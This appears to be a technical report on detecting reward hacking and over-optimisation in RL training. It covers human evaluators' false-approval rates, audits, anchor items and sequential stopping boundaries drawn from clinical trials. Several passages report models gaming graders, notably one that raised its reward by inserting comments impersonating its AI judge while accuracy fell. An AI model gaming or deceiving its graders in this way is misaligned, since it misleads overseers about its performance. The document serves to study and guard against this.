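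These human studies used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The reward rose while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model raised its reward partly by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which a person would probably notice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a stronger model can mislead a weaker grader, but only indirect evidence about human evaluators.

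### How approval can rise while correctness falls

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the false-approval rate. Then

approval = c·s + (1 − c)·f.

The table applies this formula to a checkpoint whose correctness has fallen from 50% to 45% (own calculation).

| Checkpoint | Correct (c) | Correct answers approved (s) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Overall approval |
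|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50% | 80% | 41% | 60.5% |
| Later, evaluators equally reliable | 45% | 80% | 41% | 58.6% |
| Later, wrong answers slightly more convincing | 45% | 80% | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| Later, false approvals as on QuALITY | 45% | 80% | 65% | 71.8% |

In the last row, approval has risen from about 61% to 72% although the model has got worse. A smaller rise in the false approval rate would also hide the decline. If evaluators remain equally reliable, a 5-point fall in correctness lowers approval by only 2 points, and a 3.5-point rise in the false approval rate cancels that out.

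If developers know s and f, they can recover correctness by rearranging the formula:

c = (approval − f)/(s − f).

A correction based on old error rates can be worse than no correction. In the last row, the current rates give the right answer, 45%, but with the earlier false-approval rate of 41%, the same formula gives 79% (own calculation).

A grader's error rate can change quickly during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tracked a frozen model that predicted which of an AI system's proposals would work well. Among the proposals it favoured, the share that performed below their group's average rose from 18% at step 16 to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. Human graders' error rates can change for the same reason, because they also depend on the answers being judged, and training changes those answers.

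### Auditing a sample

Developers can measure s and f at each look by auditing a random sample of the answers that evaluators have judged. The audit verdict should come from an answer key, or from experts who have no time limit and don't see the original verdict. Since expert labels are expensive, most audits will be small.

With 200 audited answers per look, about half of them wrong, a rise in false approvals from 41% to 65% would give an expected z-score of 3.6, so the audit would very probably catch it. An 80% chance of detecting the 3.5-point rise that hides the decline in the table would require about 3,000 wrong answers per look. Testing directly for the fall in correctness would take about 1,600 audited answers per look (own calculation). A small audit therefore protects only against large changes in the false-approval rate. Where an answer key can easily mark thousands of answers,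 correctness should replace approval as the primary measure.

Kenton and colleagues argue that without ground-truth labels, developers cannot tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint is best. This holds for tasks where even experts can't establish the truth, but it is too pessimistic for tasks where experts can do so slowly, because auditing a small sample supplies some of the missing labels. Experts can also be fooled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers may be misled in the same way as their evaluators, so auditors need time and sources, and preferably two of them should work independently.

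### Evaluators who change between looks

Evaluators can become more lenient, more tired or more skilled over a long run. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), the accuracy of unassisted evaluators rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, apparently through practice. Trained raters can also be very stable. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed 315 practitioners who rated children's mental health and daily functioning. After a year, most of their scores still correlated above 0.95 with the reference scores, although the correlation for behaviour had fallen from 0.953 to 0.885.

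Anchor items, which are old answers that developers mix into each look without telling the evaluators, can reveal such drift. The batch comparing step 4,000 with the starting model can serve as anchors if developers reuse the same answers each time. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, a second observer coded ten randomly chosen videos, which was enough to expose drift in one of the main observers. Detecting subtler changes requires more items. With 200 anchor verdicts per look, developers would detect an improvement as large as the one in the fact-checking study only about half the time (own calculation).

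An evaluator who remembers an anchor may repeat the old verdict. Wen and colleagues avoided this by never showing an evaluator the same question twice, and developers can rotate anchors among evaluators. But stable verdicts on anchors don't prove that the evaluation is sound, because evaluators may judge the old answers as well as ever while the new checkpoint's more persuasive answers mislead them. Only an audit of the new answers would show this.

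Evaluators who know that an answer comes from a later checkpoint may expect it to be better, so the plan should blind them to the order of checkpoints and mix the checkpoints' answers within each session. Mixing also ensures that practice or fatigue affects both checkpoints equally. These steps take almost no effort but offer limited protection. The evaluators in the QuALITY and APPS experiment worked blind and still approved more wrong answers. Evaluators may also recognise a late checkpoint by its style, such as the repeated headers in Yang and colleagues' science run.

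### Tools and AI assistance

A tool helps most when it gives evaluators information that the trained model can't influence. The programmers in the APPS study could run their own tests, but they tended to write only a few simple ones, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them. A larger hidden test suite would have exposed those programs.

AI assistance has a more mixed record. Jain and colleagues studied it on 280 statements about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. Showing evaluators only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made evaluators rely on the AI too much, and they did worse than unassisted evaluators where it was wrong. By the last wave, the quotations no longer helped, and the version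 that included the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that suggesting two possible answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but brought no significant gain where it was wrong. In a larger study with 416 evaluators, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that when an AI divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was not controlled, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

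Assistance can raise evaluators' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. If the assistant resembles the training grader, it may well miss the same flaws that the grader misses and the model has learned to exploit. Developers should therefore show evaluators evidence instead of verdicts, keep some evaluators unassisted, and compare the two groups' false-approval rates on audited answers.

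Another option is an AI critic that argues against each answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alongside the model, which kept the weaker judge reliable for much longer. Without a word limit, though, the critic won by writing at length, and they did not test it on human judges.

### Which tasks suit plain human preference

The larger the gap between s and f, the better human judgement can track correctness on a task. In the approval example, the gap is 39 points for the earlier checkpoint, so a 10-point change in correctness moves approval by about 4 points. With false approvals at 65%, the gap is only 15 points. Developers can measure the gap before a run by having evaluators judge a small pilot set with known answers, and a small gap is a good reason to choose another primary measure.

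Plain preference suits tasks where evaluators can see what matters in the answer and have time to read all of it, such as tone, clarity, short pieces of writing and simple formatting instructions. Even for these tasks, the plan needs its separate harm measure for flattery.

Evaluators' preferences are a poor primary measure of performance on code, mathematics, factual claims and questions about long documents. These tasks need answer keys, hidden tests or expert audits. Pairwise comparison may make matters worse. When Kenton and colleagues let their AI judge choose between two solutions instead of grading a single solution, the model learned to exploit the judge faster.

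Evaluating advice requires evidence about what happened afterwards. In the shopping study, participants' average rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 after they learned whether their purchase met their requirements.

Evaluators need to check the final result of an AI agent's long tasks, because a summary or a few screenshots may not show whether the agent finished the job. In *OSReward* (2026), automatic judges saw only the last five screenshots of each computer task. Their false-approval rate rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps, and a person given the same screenshots would lack the same information.

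## Setting the harm boundary across planned looks

Even with reliable evaluators, 400 verdicts comparing two equally good checkpoints will rarely split exactly 200 to 200. The harm boundary is how lopsided the verdicts must be before the developers halt the run, and where to set it depends on the number of looks.

### How repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

In a single test, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, since chance alone produces such a score 5% of the time. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the false-alarm rate rises when investigators apply the same threshold at each look at accumulating data and stop the first time a score crosses it. With five looks the rate is 14.2%, according to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for trial-design software. With ten it is nearly 20%. McPherson calculated in 1974 that testing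 each of the ten looks at the 1.07% level would bring the total back to 5%, as James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts.

Testing at 5% at each of five looks gives a total chance of a false stop below 25%, because the looks share data. If each look adds an equal batch, half the data at the second look were already there at the first, and four fifths of the data at the fifth were there at the fourth. An unlucky early batch therefore tends to push several successive z-scores past the threshold, but these crossings count as one false stop because a trial can only stop once.

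### Boundaries for accumulating data

Suppose evaluators compare the same two models at all five looks, adding 400 verdicts each time for a total of 2,000. The table gives the absolute z-score needed to stop under three classical boundaries; a harmful result would have a negative z-score. Each boundary keeps the false-alarm rate across all five looks at about 5% for both directions combined, or about 2.5% for harm alone.

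| Look | Verdicts so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 800 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.41 | 2.04 | close to 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but the threshold at the last look is noticeably higher than a single test would require. Under the Haybittle-Peto rule of thumb, investigators stop early only for a score of 3 or more. This uses so little of the allowed error that they can treat the last look almost as an ordinary test.

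The O'Brien-Fleming thresholds change from look to look as z-scores, but Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, point out that the boundary is constant when expressed as the raw difference in outcomes between the two groups. In the example, the newer model crosses the boundary at any look if it falls 46 wins short of half (own calculation). The threshold is therefore 154 wins out of 400 at the first look, or 39%, and 954 out of 2,000 at the last, or 48%. A shortfall of 46 would be extremely surprising after 400 verdicts but only moderately surprising after 2,000, because chance shortfalls grow with the square root of the number of verdicts.

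One formula covers both the Pocock and the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At look k out of K, the threshold is

C × (k/K)^(Δ − 0.5)

where the designer picks Δ and then finds the C that gives the desired total error. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, use this family for rules that stop a trial when too many patients suffer side effects. Setting Δ to 0.5 makes the exponent zero, which gives Pocock's constant threshold. Setting it to 0 gives O'Brien-Fleming, and values in between give compromises.

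These boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at fixed spacing. Lan and DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with error spending. Investigators choose in advance a curve that sets how much of the total error they may have used by the time each fraction of the data has arrived. At each look they calculate the threshold that uses exactly the newly available error. If the curve is a straight line and the total is 2.5%, a first look at 20% of the data may use 0.5%, which gives a threshold of 2.58 (own calculation). If the second look comes at 60% of the data instead of 40%, it may use another 1%. The timing can shift for practical reasons but not because an early result looked worrying. Developers who want to look whenever they are worried need an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often they look.

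### Why strictness at early looks suits claims of benefit

Stata's *gsbounds* manual describes O'Brien-Fleming boundaries as extremely conservative at early looks. This makes sense when investigators hope to show that a drug works, because early estimates vary widely, doctors will not change their practice because of a handful of patients, and a trial that stops early for benefit learns little about rare side effects. Being strict early also raises the final threshold only slightly, to 2.04 from the 1.96 used for a single analysis.

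These reasons apply much less to harm. Nobody needs a persuasive estimate of exactly how harmful a drug is before taking patients off it, and waiting for one exposes more people to the drug. According to FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), it is usually appropriate to require less rigorous proof of harm than of benefit. The guidance makes an exception when the drug also seems to be helping, because the committee then needs a precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

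The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a good test of this advice. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs suppressed the extra beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed such drugs because they believed this would save lives. CAST, which began enrolling patients in 1987, accepted only those in whom a drug suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Investigators then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo. Like a reward model's score, suppression was a proxy, and every patient assigned to a drug had already done well on it.

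DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators had planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, for benefit only. Before the trial began, the monitoring committee tightened this to 2.5% and added a harm boundary at the same level, using error spending. When the committee first looked at outcomes, in September 1988, 19 of 571 patients on the drugs had died suddenly, compared with 3 of 576 on placebo. The committee had chosen not to know which group was which. It judged that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected over the whole trial, were too few to act on, and decided to meet again in six months.

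That result would have crossed the harm boundary. But some clinics had been slow to report deaths, and once their reports were in, the September count was 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. On a simple comparison of proportions, the z-score moves from −3.5 to −2.2 (own calculation). DeMets and Friedman note that the committee would have been in a very awkward position if it had stopped the trial and then seen the evidence weaken.

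The trend soon grew stronger. In March 1989 the committee learned which group was which, and asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. In April it recommended stopping two of the three drugs. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 33 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia among 730 patients taking those drugs, compared with 9 among 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group.

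By then the trial had recorded only about 15% of its expected events. The results for all three drugs combined had crossed the committee's harm boundary, but an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z-score of about −5. The arrhythmia figures for the two drugs give −3.7 (own calculation), so a committee using that boundary would have had to override its own rule or let more patients die.

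An early sign of harm can also be misleading. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman) describes HERS, a trial of hormones in women with heart disease. Early on, the women taking hormones had more deaths from heart disease (p = 0.02), and the result for serious heart problems seemed certain to cross the harm boundary. The monitoring committee voted to continue, the trend reversed, and by the end the two groups' rates were almost identical. Most of the nine trials in that collection used equally strict boundaries for benefit and harm, so the advice to require less evidence for harm than for benefit is far from universally followed.

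The case for a lenient early boundary is stronger for an RL run than for a drug trial, because developers can resume a run from a saved checkpoint if further labels show that the alarm was false, whereas a trial stopped by mistake may never restart. Good early results, however, shouldn't lead an RL plan to cancel later looks, because performance can still decline. Martens and colleagues likewise do not use their safety rules to stop a trial early and declare a treatment safe.

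### Fresh labels at every look

The methods of Emerson and colleagues require a constant treatment effect, which an RL run does not have. Pooling old verdicts with new ones can weaken the evidence of a decline. At step 8,000 in the worked example, adding the 400 verdicts that compared step 6,000 with step 4,000 doubles the data but moves the expected z-score from −3.2 to −2.9 (own calculation).

The plan should therefore test each new checkpoint on its own fresh labels. The looks then share no data, so chance errors at one don't affect the next. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across five looks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, compared with 14.2% when data accumulate.

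A harm boundary needs to guard against chance results in only one direction. To keep false halts to 2.5% over five looks, the error p at each look must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.5% and a threshold of z = 2.57. Pocock's 2.41 would be slightly too lenient here, with false halts in 3.9% of runs (own calculation).

The looks are nearly, but not fully, independent, because the same evaluators judge prompts from the same pool each time. Random differences between evaluators matter little, but a consistent preference can cause many false halts. If evaluators favour the older checkpoint's style and choose it 52% of the time when the two checkpoints are equally good, a threshold of 2.57 would falsely halt 18% of runs instead of 2.5% (own calculation). Changing the boundary does not correct this bias, so the anchor items and audits are needed to detect it.

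When each look uses separate data, error spending is simple addition, so developers can divide the 2.5% however they like. If they are confident that a decline will not come before step 4,000, they might allow 0.1% at each of the first two looks and about 0.77% at each of the other three. The later thresholds fall to 2.42, and the chance of catching the decline in the example by step 8,000 rises from 76% to 81%. But this division does worse if the decline comes early. A checkpoint at step 4,000 that would win only 42% of comparisons would set off an alarm at that look 56% of the time, compared with 75% under equal thresholds (own calculation). Equal thresholds are the safer default because the timing of over-optimisation varies widely between similar runs.

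### Halting probabilities in the worked example

Emerson and colleagues argue that it hardly matters how designers first write down a stopping rule, as long as they work out how it will behave. For a harm boundary, that means calculating how often it halts a run whose true performance is not falling and how often it detects declines of several sizes.

The table does this for three boundaries, with 400 comparisons at each look and no ties. The false-halt column assumes a run in which every checkpoint is exactly as good as the one it is compared with. The last two columns use the logarithmic curve and leave out the few runs that a false alarm would already have stopped at step 4,000 (own calculation).

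| Boundary | Halt if the new checkpoint wins at most | False halts over five looks | Fall caught by step 6,000 | Fall caught by step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2.57 | 174 of 400 | 2.5% | 5% | 76% |
| z = 1.96 | 180 of 400 | 12% | 15% | 91% |
| z = 1.28 | 187 of 400 | 41% | 36% | 98% |

A boundary of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, halts about one flat run in eight over five separate looks. False halts are much rarer in runs that are still improving. At the second look in the example, where the true win rate is 53%, even a boundary of 1.28 gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time. Most false halts therefore occur in runs that have levelled off, where stopping sacrifices the least improvement.

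Haybittle and Peto's threshold of 3 would detect the fall by step 8,000 only 60% of the time. All of these boundaries would almost certainly detect it at step 10,000, where the checkpoint wins 34% of comparisons. Training is finished by then, but the alarm would still give the developers a reason to release an earlier checkpoint.

The catch rates depend heavily on how fast performance falls. A checkpoint exactly at the 45% margin has an expected z-score of −2, so a single look detects it 28% of the time with a boundary of 2.57, 52% with 1.96 and 76% with 1.28 (own calculation). If the gain declined as slowly as in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model would reach the margin only around step 9,000, and with a strict boundary and 400 labels the run would probably finish without being halted.

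All three boundaries test whether performance has fallen at all, so they compare the observed win rate with 50%. Developers use the margin to decide which declines the plan must catch. A rule could instead require strong evidence that the loss exceeds the margin, by comparing the win rate with 45%. With the same threshold of 2.57, the alarm would then sound only if the checkpoint won fewer than 39% of comparisons, and the look at step 8,000 would catch the decline only 9% of the time (own calculation). Such a rule would rarely interrupt a run for a tolerable loss, but it would need several times as many labels to be useful.

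### Weighing false halts against missed declines

A 2.5% error rate is a convention from drug approval, where a false claim of benefit may put a useless drug on the market for years. RL developers have no particular reason to adopt it. They can choose a boundary by comparing the consequences of halting a good run with those of continuing one whose true performance is falling.

Let q be the probability that the run will decline as in the example, F the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed decline, meaning here that the run continues past step 8,000. Leaving aside runs that follow some other path, the expected cost of mistakes is

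(1 − q) × (false-halt rate) × F + q × (miss rate) × M.

If a decline is as likely as not and a missed decline is as bad as a false halt, the expected loss is 0.13 times the loss from one false halt with the boundary at 2.57, 0.10 times at 1.96 and 0.22 times at 1.28. Moving the boundary from 2.57 to 1.96 raises the false-halt rate by about 9 percentage points and lowers the miss rate by about 15. With a decline as likely as not, that is worthwhile if a missed decline is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a false halt. Moving from 1.96 to 1.28 raises the false-halt rate by 29 points and lowers the miss rate by only 6, so it is worthwhile only if a missed decline is more than 4.5 times as bad. If the probability of a decline is 20%, these two break-even ratios rise to 2.5 and 18 (own calculation).

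A false halt leaves hardware idle, delays the run and uses up labels to show that nothing was wrong. A missed decline wastes 2,000 steps in the example. The harm is much greater if someone might release the damaged model, or if training has gone so far that a corrected reward cannot repair it, as happened when Wolf and colleagues continued training from an over-optimised model. For most runs, a missed decline is probably somewhat worse than a false halt, but not ten times worse. This favours a boundary near 1.96 unless the developers have good reason to think a decline unlikely.

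Developers can do better than any single threshold by collecting more labels only when a result looks suspicious. For example, a z-score of −1.28 or below could prompt another 400 comparisons, with new prompts and new answers, and the developers would halt the run only if the second batch scored −1.64 or below. False halts over five looks stay at 2.5%, as with the single threshold of 2.57, but the chance of catching the fall by step 8,000 rises from 76% to 93%. In a flat run, the extra batches add an average of 200 verdicts to the planned 2,000 (own calculation). Training can pause while evaluators judge the second batch. That batch must be scored separately, because a chance result in the first would otherwise count twice.

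### Several harms at once

A plan that monitors win rate, invented facts, dangerous advice and flattery at each of five looks involves 20 tests. Keeping the overall chance of a false halt to 2.5% requires a threshold of about 3.02 on each test (own calculation), which is so strict that the plan would miss many real problems.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme on older women's health, faced this difficulty in its trial of combined hormone therapy. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the organisers handled it. The trial gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, mainly to find out whether the hormones prevented heart disease. The investigators already suspected that the hormones might cause breast cancer.

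To set the boundaries, the trial's statisticians wrote out imaginary interim results with different mixtures of benefit and harm, and asked each member of the monitoring committee whether those results would justify stopping. The answers showed which outcomes the members cared about most, and the statisticians designed the rules to match. Developers who find it hard to judge how bad a false halt would be could do the same before a run. For example, they could decide what they would do if the checkpoint at step 6,000 won 44% of comparisons but made fewer factual errors.

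The final plan allowed a total error of 5% for benefit and 10% for harm, because the volunteers were healthy and the committee wanted to protect them. Breast cancer had its own harm boundary. The other harms shared a second 10%, which made their boundaries much stricter. All the boundaries had the O'Brien-Fleming shape, spread over 15 half-yearly looks and a final analysis. The threshold for breast cancer was −2.32 at the tenth look, which implies about −7.3 at the first (own calculation). The plan therefore offered almost no protection in the first year, even with the larger total error for harm.

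The plan also required evidence that the treatment was harmful on balance. A global index counted only each woman's first monitored event. These events included heart disease, stroke, several cancers, hip fracture and death from other causes. The committee would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its boundary and the index had a z-score below −1.0. The index requirement was weak on its own, since it would be met by chance 16% of the time, but it prevented a single bad result from ending a trial that was otherwise helping people.

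The table gives the main results of the tenth look, with data up to February 2002. A negative z-score means the women taking hormones did worse.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | z-score | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
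| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | +1.89 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | +2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

The breast cancer statistic had crossed its boundary, and the index supported overall harm even though hip fractures and colorectal cancer were less common among the women taking hormones. The statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data, and the breast cancer statistic was still past the boundary, at −2.92. This was a limited check because it reused almost all the earlier data. On 31 May 2002 the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years early.

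The z-scores in the table also depend on the designers' assumption that the hormones would take years to have their full effect, which was wrong for some diseases. Because of it, their test gave little weight to events soon after a woman joined. With equal weights, the score for heart disease would have been −2.09 instead of −1.23, which suggests that the weighting had hidden an early harm. The score for breast cancer would have been −2.05, which does not cross the boundary. When HERS reported early heart problems in 1998, the committee asked to see unweighted scores too. By early 2000 these suggested early increases in heart disease and stroke. No single disease had crossed its boundary, so the trial continued, but the committee made sure participants were told about the risks. An RL plan that sets a strict boundary at early looks because its designers expect a late decline depends on the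 same kind of assumption.

A global index could help in RL where harms and benefits matter about equally, for example if answers become less complete but also less often wrong. Developers should not use the overall win rate as the index, however, because flattery can raise it and so block the separate harm measure's alarm. A closer equivalent of the trial's index would be the share of answers that contain at least one of the listed failures. The plan should give a failure as serious as dangerous medical advice its own share of the allowed error, as the trial did for breast cancer, and let it halt the run whatever the index shows.

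## Rules for unplanned looks and for locating the turning point

The boundaries so far require developers to fix in advance how many times they will look and how many labels they will collect each time. During a run, they may have reason to depart from that plan. If answers suddenly double in length between two looks, developers may want an extra look. If evaluators return labels a few at a time, developers may see a decline before the batch is complete and want to stop early. Both departures create more chances of a false halt, but they need different remedies.

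An extra look needs only a share of the total allowed error, as long as evaluators judge fresh answers and the developers fix the batch size before they see any labels. In the worked example, developers could reserve 0.5% of the 2.5% for two unplanned looks, which leaves 0.4% for each of the five planned ones. The threshold for halting at a planned look would drop from 174 wins out of 400 to 173, and the chance of catching the fall at step 8,000 would drop from 74% to 71%. At an unplanned look, the threshold would be 171 wins, and the chance of catching the same fall would be 64% (own calculation). Developers who don't know how many extra looks they will want can assign half of the reserve to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the reserve never runs out.

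Because the labels are new, what prompted the look doesn't matter. But the developers must stick to the batch size. If they check the z-score as labels come in and halt as soon as it looks bad enough, the error rate no longer holds.

### What peeking costs

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated this kind of peeking. They wanted to certify that an update to a language model had changed no more than 2% of its decisions outside the area the developers meant to change. In the simulation the true rate was exactly 2%, where a valid procedure should issue a certificate at most 5% of the time. An auditor who calculated an ordinary 95% confidence bound once, after 20,000 samples, issued a certificate in 4.4% of cases. An auditor who recalculated the bound after every five samples, and stopped as soon as it fell below 2%, issued a certificate in 33.2% of cases. Half of those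 false certificates came within the first 1,275 samples.

The simulation counts changed decisions rather than losses of quality, and the error is passing a bad update instead of halting a good run. Repeated checking makes either error more likely, because one chance result among thousands of checks is enough to cause it.

### Building a test as a bet

An anytime-valid test allows constant checking. One way to build such a test is to bet on each label against the claim that the current checkpoint is at least as good as the comparison checkpoint.

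An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each label, the bettor stakes 10% of current wealth, at even odds, on the evaluator preferring the comparison checkpoint. Wealth is multiplied by 1.10 if the evaluator prefers that checkpoint, multiplied by 0.90 if the evaluator prefers the current one, and unchanged after a tie. Here are five labels worked by hand.

| Label | Evaluator prefers | Calculation | Wealth |
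|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | comparison checkpoint | 1 × 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | comparison checkpoint | 1.10 × 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 | current checkpoint | 1.21 × 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 4 | comparison checkpoint | 1.09 × 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 5 | current checkpoint | 1.20 × 0.90 | 1.08 |

If the two checkpoints are equally good, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1, so the game is fair. If the current checkpoint is better, the bets lose money on average. High wealth is therefore evidence that the current checkpoint is worse. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed probability of a false alarm, so the threshold is 40 for α = 2.5%.

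The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, apply to the monitoring of deployed models. If the current checkpoint is no worse than the comparison checkpoint, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If many gamblers play this game and each walks away on reaching 40, their average wealth can't exceed the 1 they started with, because the game is fair at best. If a fraction p of them reach 40, those gamblers alone contribute at least 40p to the average, so p is at most 1/40. This bound covers reaching 40 at any time, so it holds no matter when or how often someone looks.

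The size of the stake determines which declines the test finds quickly. Each multiplier is the probability of a verdict if the true win rate is 45%, divided by its probability if the rate is 50%. This gives 0.55/0.50 = 1.10 for a loss and 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for a win. A 10% stake is therefore best for a checkpoint at the margin, and a 16% stake is best for one that wins 42%. The average number of labels before an alarm is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average logarithm of the multiplier, as Polson and colleagues prove for likelihood ratios of this kind. The table gives this average for a threshold of 40, with a small allowance because the last bet usually takes wealth slightly past the threshold (own calculation).

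| True win rate of the current checkpoint | 10% stake | 16% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (step 6,000) | may never sound | may never sound |
| 45% (the margin) | 750 labels | 1,190 labels |
| 42% (step 8,000) | 340 labels | 290 labels |
| 34% (step 10,000) | 140 labels | 100 labels |

Larger stakes detect large declines sooner but lose money on small ones. With a 16% stake, wealth tends to shrink if the true win rate is above 46%, even if the checkpoint is worse. A 10% stake is the better default because it does only slightly worse when the true win rate is 42% and much better when the decline is small. Another option is to split the starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results, which is still a fair game. Usama and Qadir did this in the better of their two anytime-valid tests, putting half the wealth on the case of no unintended changes and spreading the rest over nine other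 rates. This test issued false certificates in 3.3% of simulated audits, within the 5% limit despite constant checking.

Ville's inequality does not limit false alarms when evaluators are biased. With a 10% stake and the 52% preference for the older checkpoint considered earlier, a batch of 400 labels would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for unbiased evaluators. If labelling continued indefinitely, the biased evaluators would eventually cause a false alarm in nearly half of all cases (own calculation).

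### What the flexibility costs

The 0.7% reflects the test's protection against a false alarm at any point in an endless stream of labels. A developer who stops at 400 labels leaves some of that protection unused but still needs stronger evidence to halt. After 400 labels, a planned test with a 2.5% error rate would call for a halt at 180 wins or fewer. With 180 wins, the bettor's wealth is only 7.4, and it reaches the 40 needed for a halt only with 171 wins or fewer.

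If the true win rate is 42%, the planned test detects the decline 90% of the time and the betting test about 71%. But the betting test can stop early, so it uses about 300 labels on average. When there is no decline, it saves almost no labels. For a plan with five looks, each allowed an error probability of only 0.5%, the wealth threshold rises to 200. The betting test then needs up to about 600 labels at step 8,000 to match the planned test with 400 (own calculation).

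The penalty was smaller in the audits by Usama and Qadir. For an update with no unintended changes, their one-sided test needed 172 samples, and they proved that no valid sequential procedure could average fewer than about 149. Their more general method, which gives a valid upper bound on the rate of change at every moment, needed 451. These conditions are favourable because an unbroken string of identical results is the easiest evidence to bet on, while human preferences near 50% are much harder.

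If evaluators deliver their labels in one batch, a planned test is the better choice. Betting is worth its drawbacks when the number of labels isn't known in advance, or when labels arrive gradually during training, since an alarm after 150 labels can then save many hours of computing.

### Why one long test misses a late decline

A team that labels continuously could bet from a single account throughout the run. The guarantee would hold with a threshold of 40, without dividing the error among looks, but the account shrinks quickly while the model is improving.

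In the worked example, suppose evaluators give 400 labels at each look, comparing the current checkpoint with the best earlier one. By step 6,000, typical wealth would have shrunk to about one billionth. With the decline at step 8,000, it would then take about 2,200 labels to raise that wealth to 40, compared with 340 for a new account. The checkpoint at step 10,000 wins only 34% of comparisons, but the run would still end with typical wealth around 0.005 and no alarm (own calculation).

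Change detection deals with this problem. It looks for the moment when a stream of data shifts from one state to another, and its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it in a form that fits the betting account:

new wealth = multiplier × max(old wealth, 1).

Whenever wealth has fallen below 1, the developers raise it to 1 before the next bet. This erases losses from the period of improvement, so they don't delay detection once the decline begins. A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds 1 to the wealth before every label, whatever its current value. This is equivalent to starting a new test at each label and summing the wealth of all the tests.

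Shin and colleagues illustrate the approach with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that did badly in the 2010–11 season. They monitored the scoring margin in each game for a shift from an average of −1 or below to one above +1. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They didn't need a model of how the scores varied, only the assumption that the margin in any game stayed within 80 points. This is useful for graded answers, whose scores rarely follow a neat distribution. But as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes, the user must still define in advance the states before and after the change, and the two can't overlap. So in an RL run, the developers have to decide beforehand what counts as no decline.

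### Average time to a false alarm

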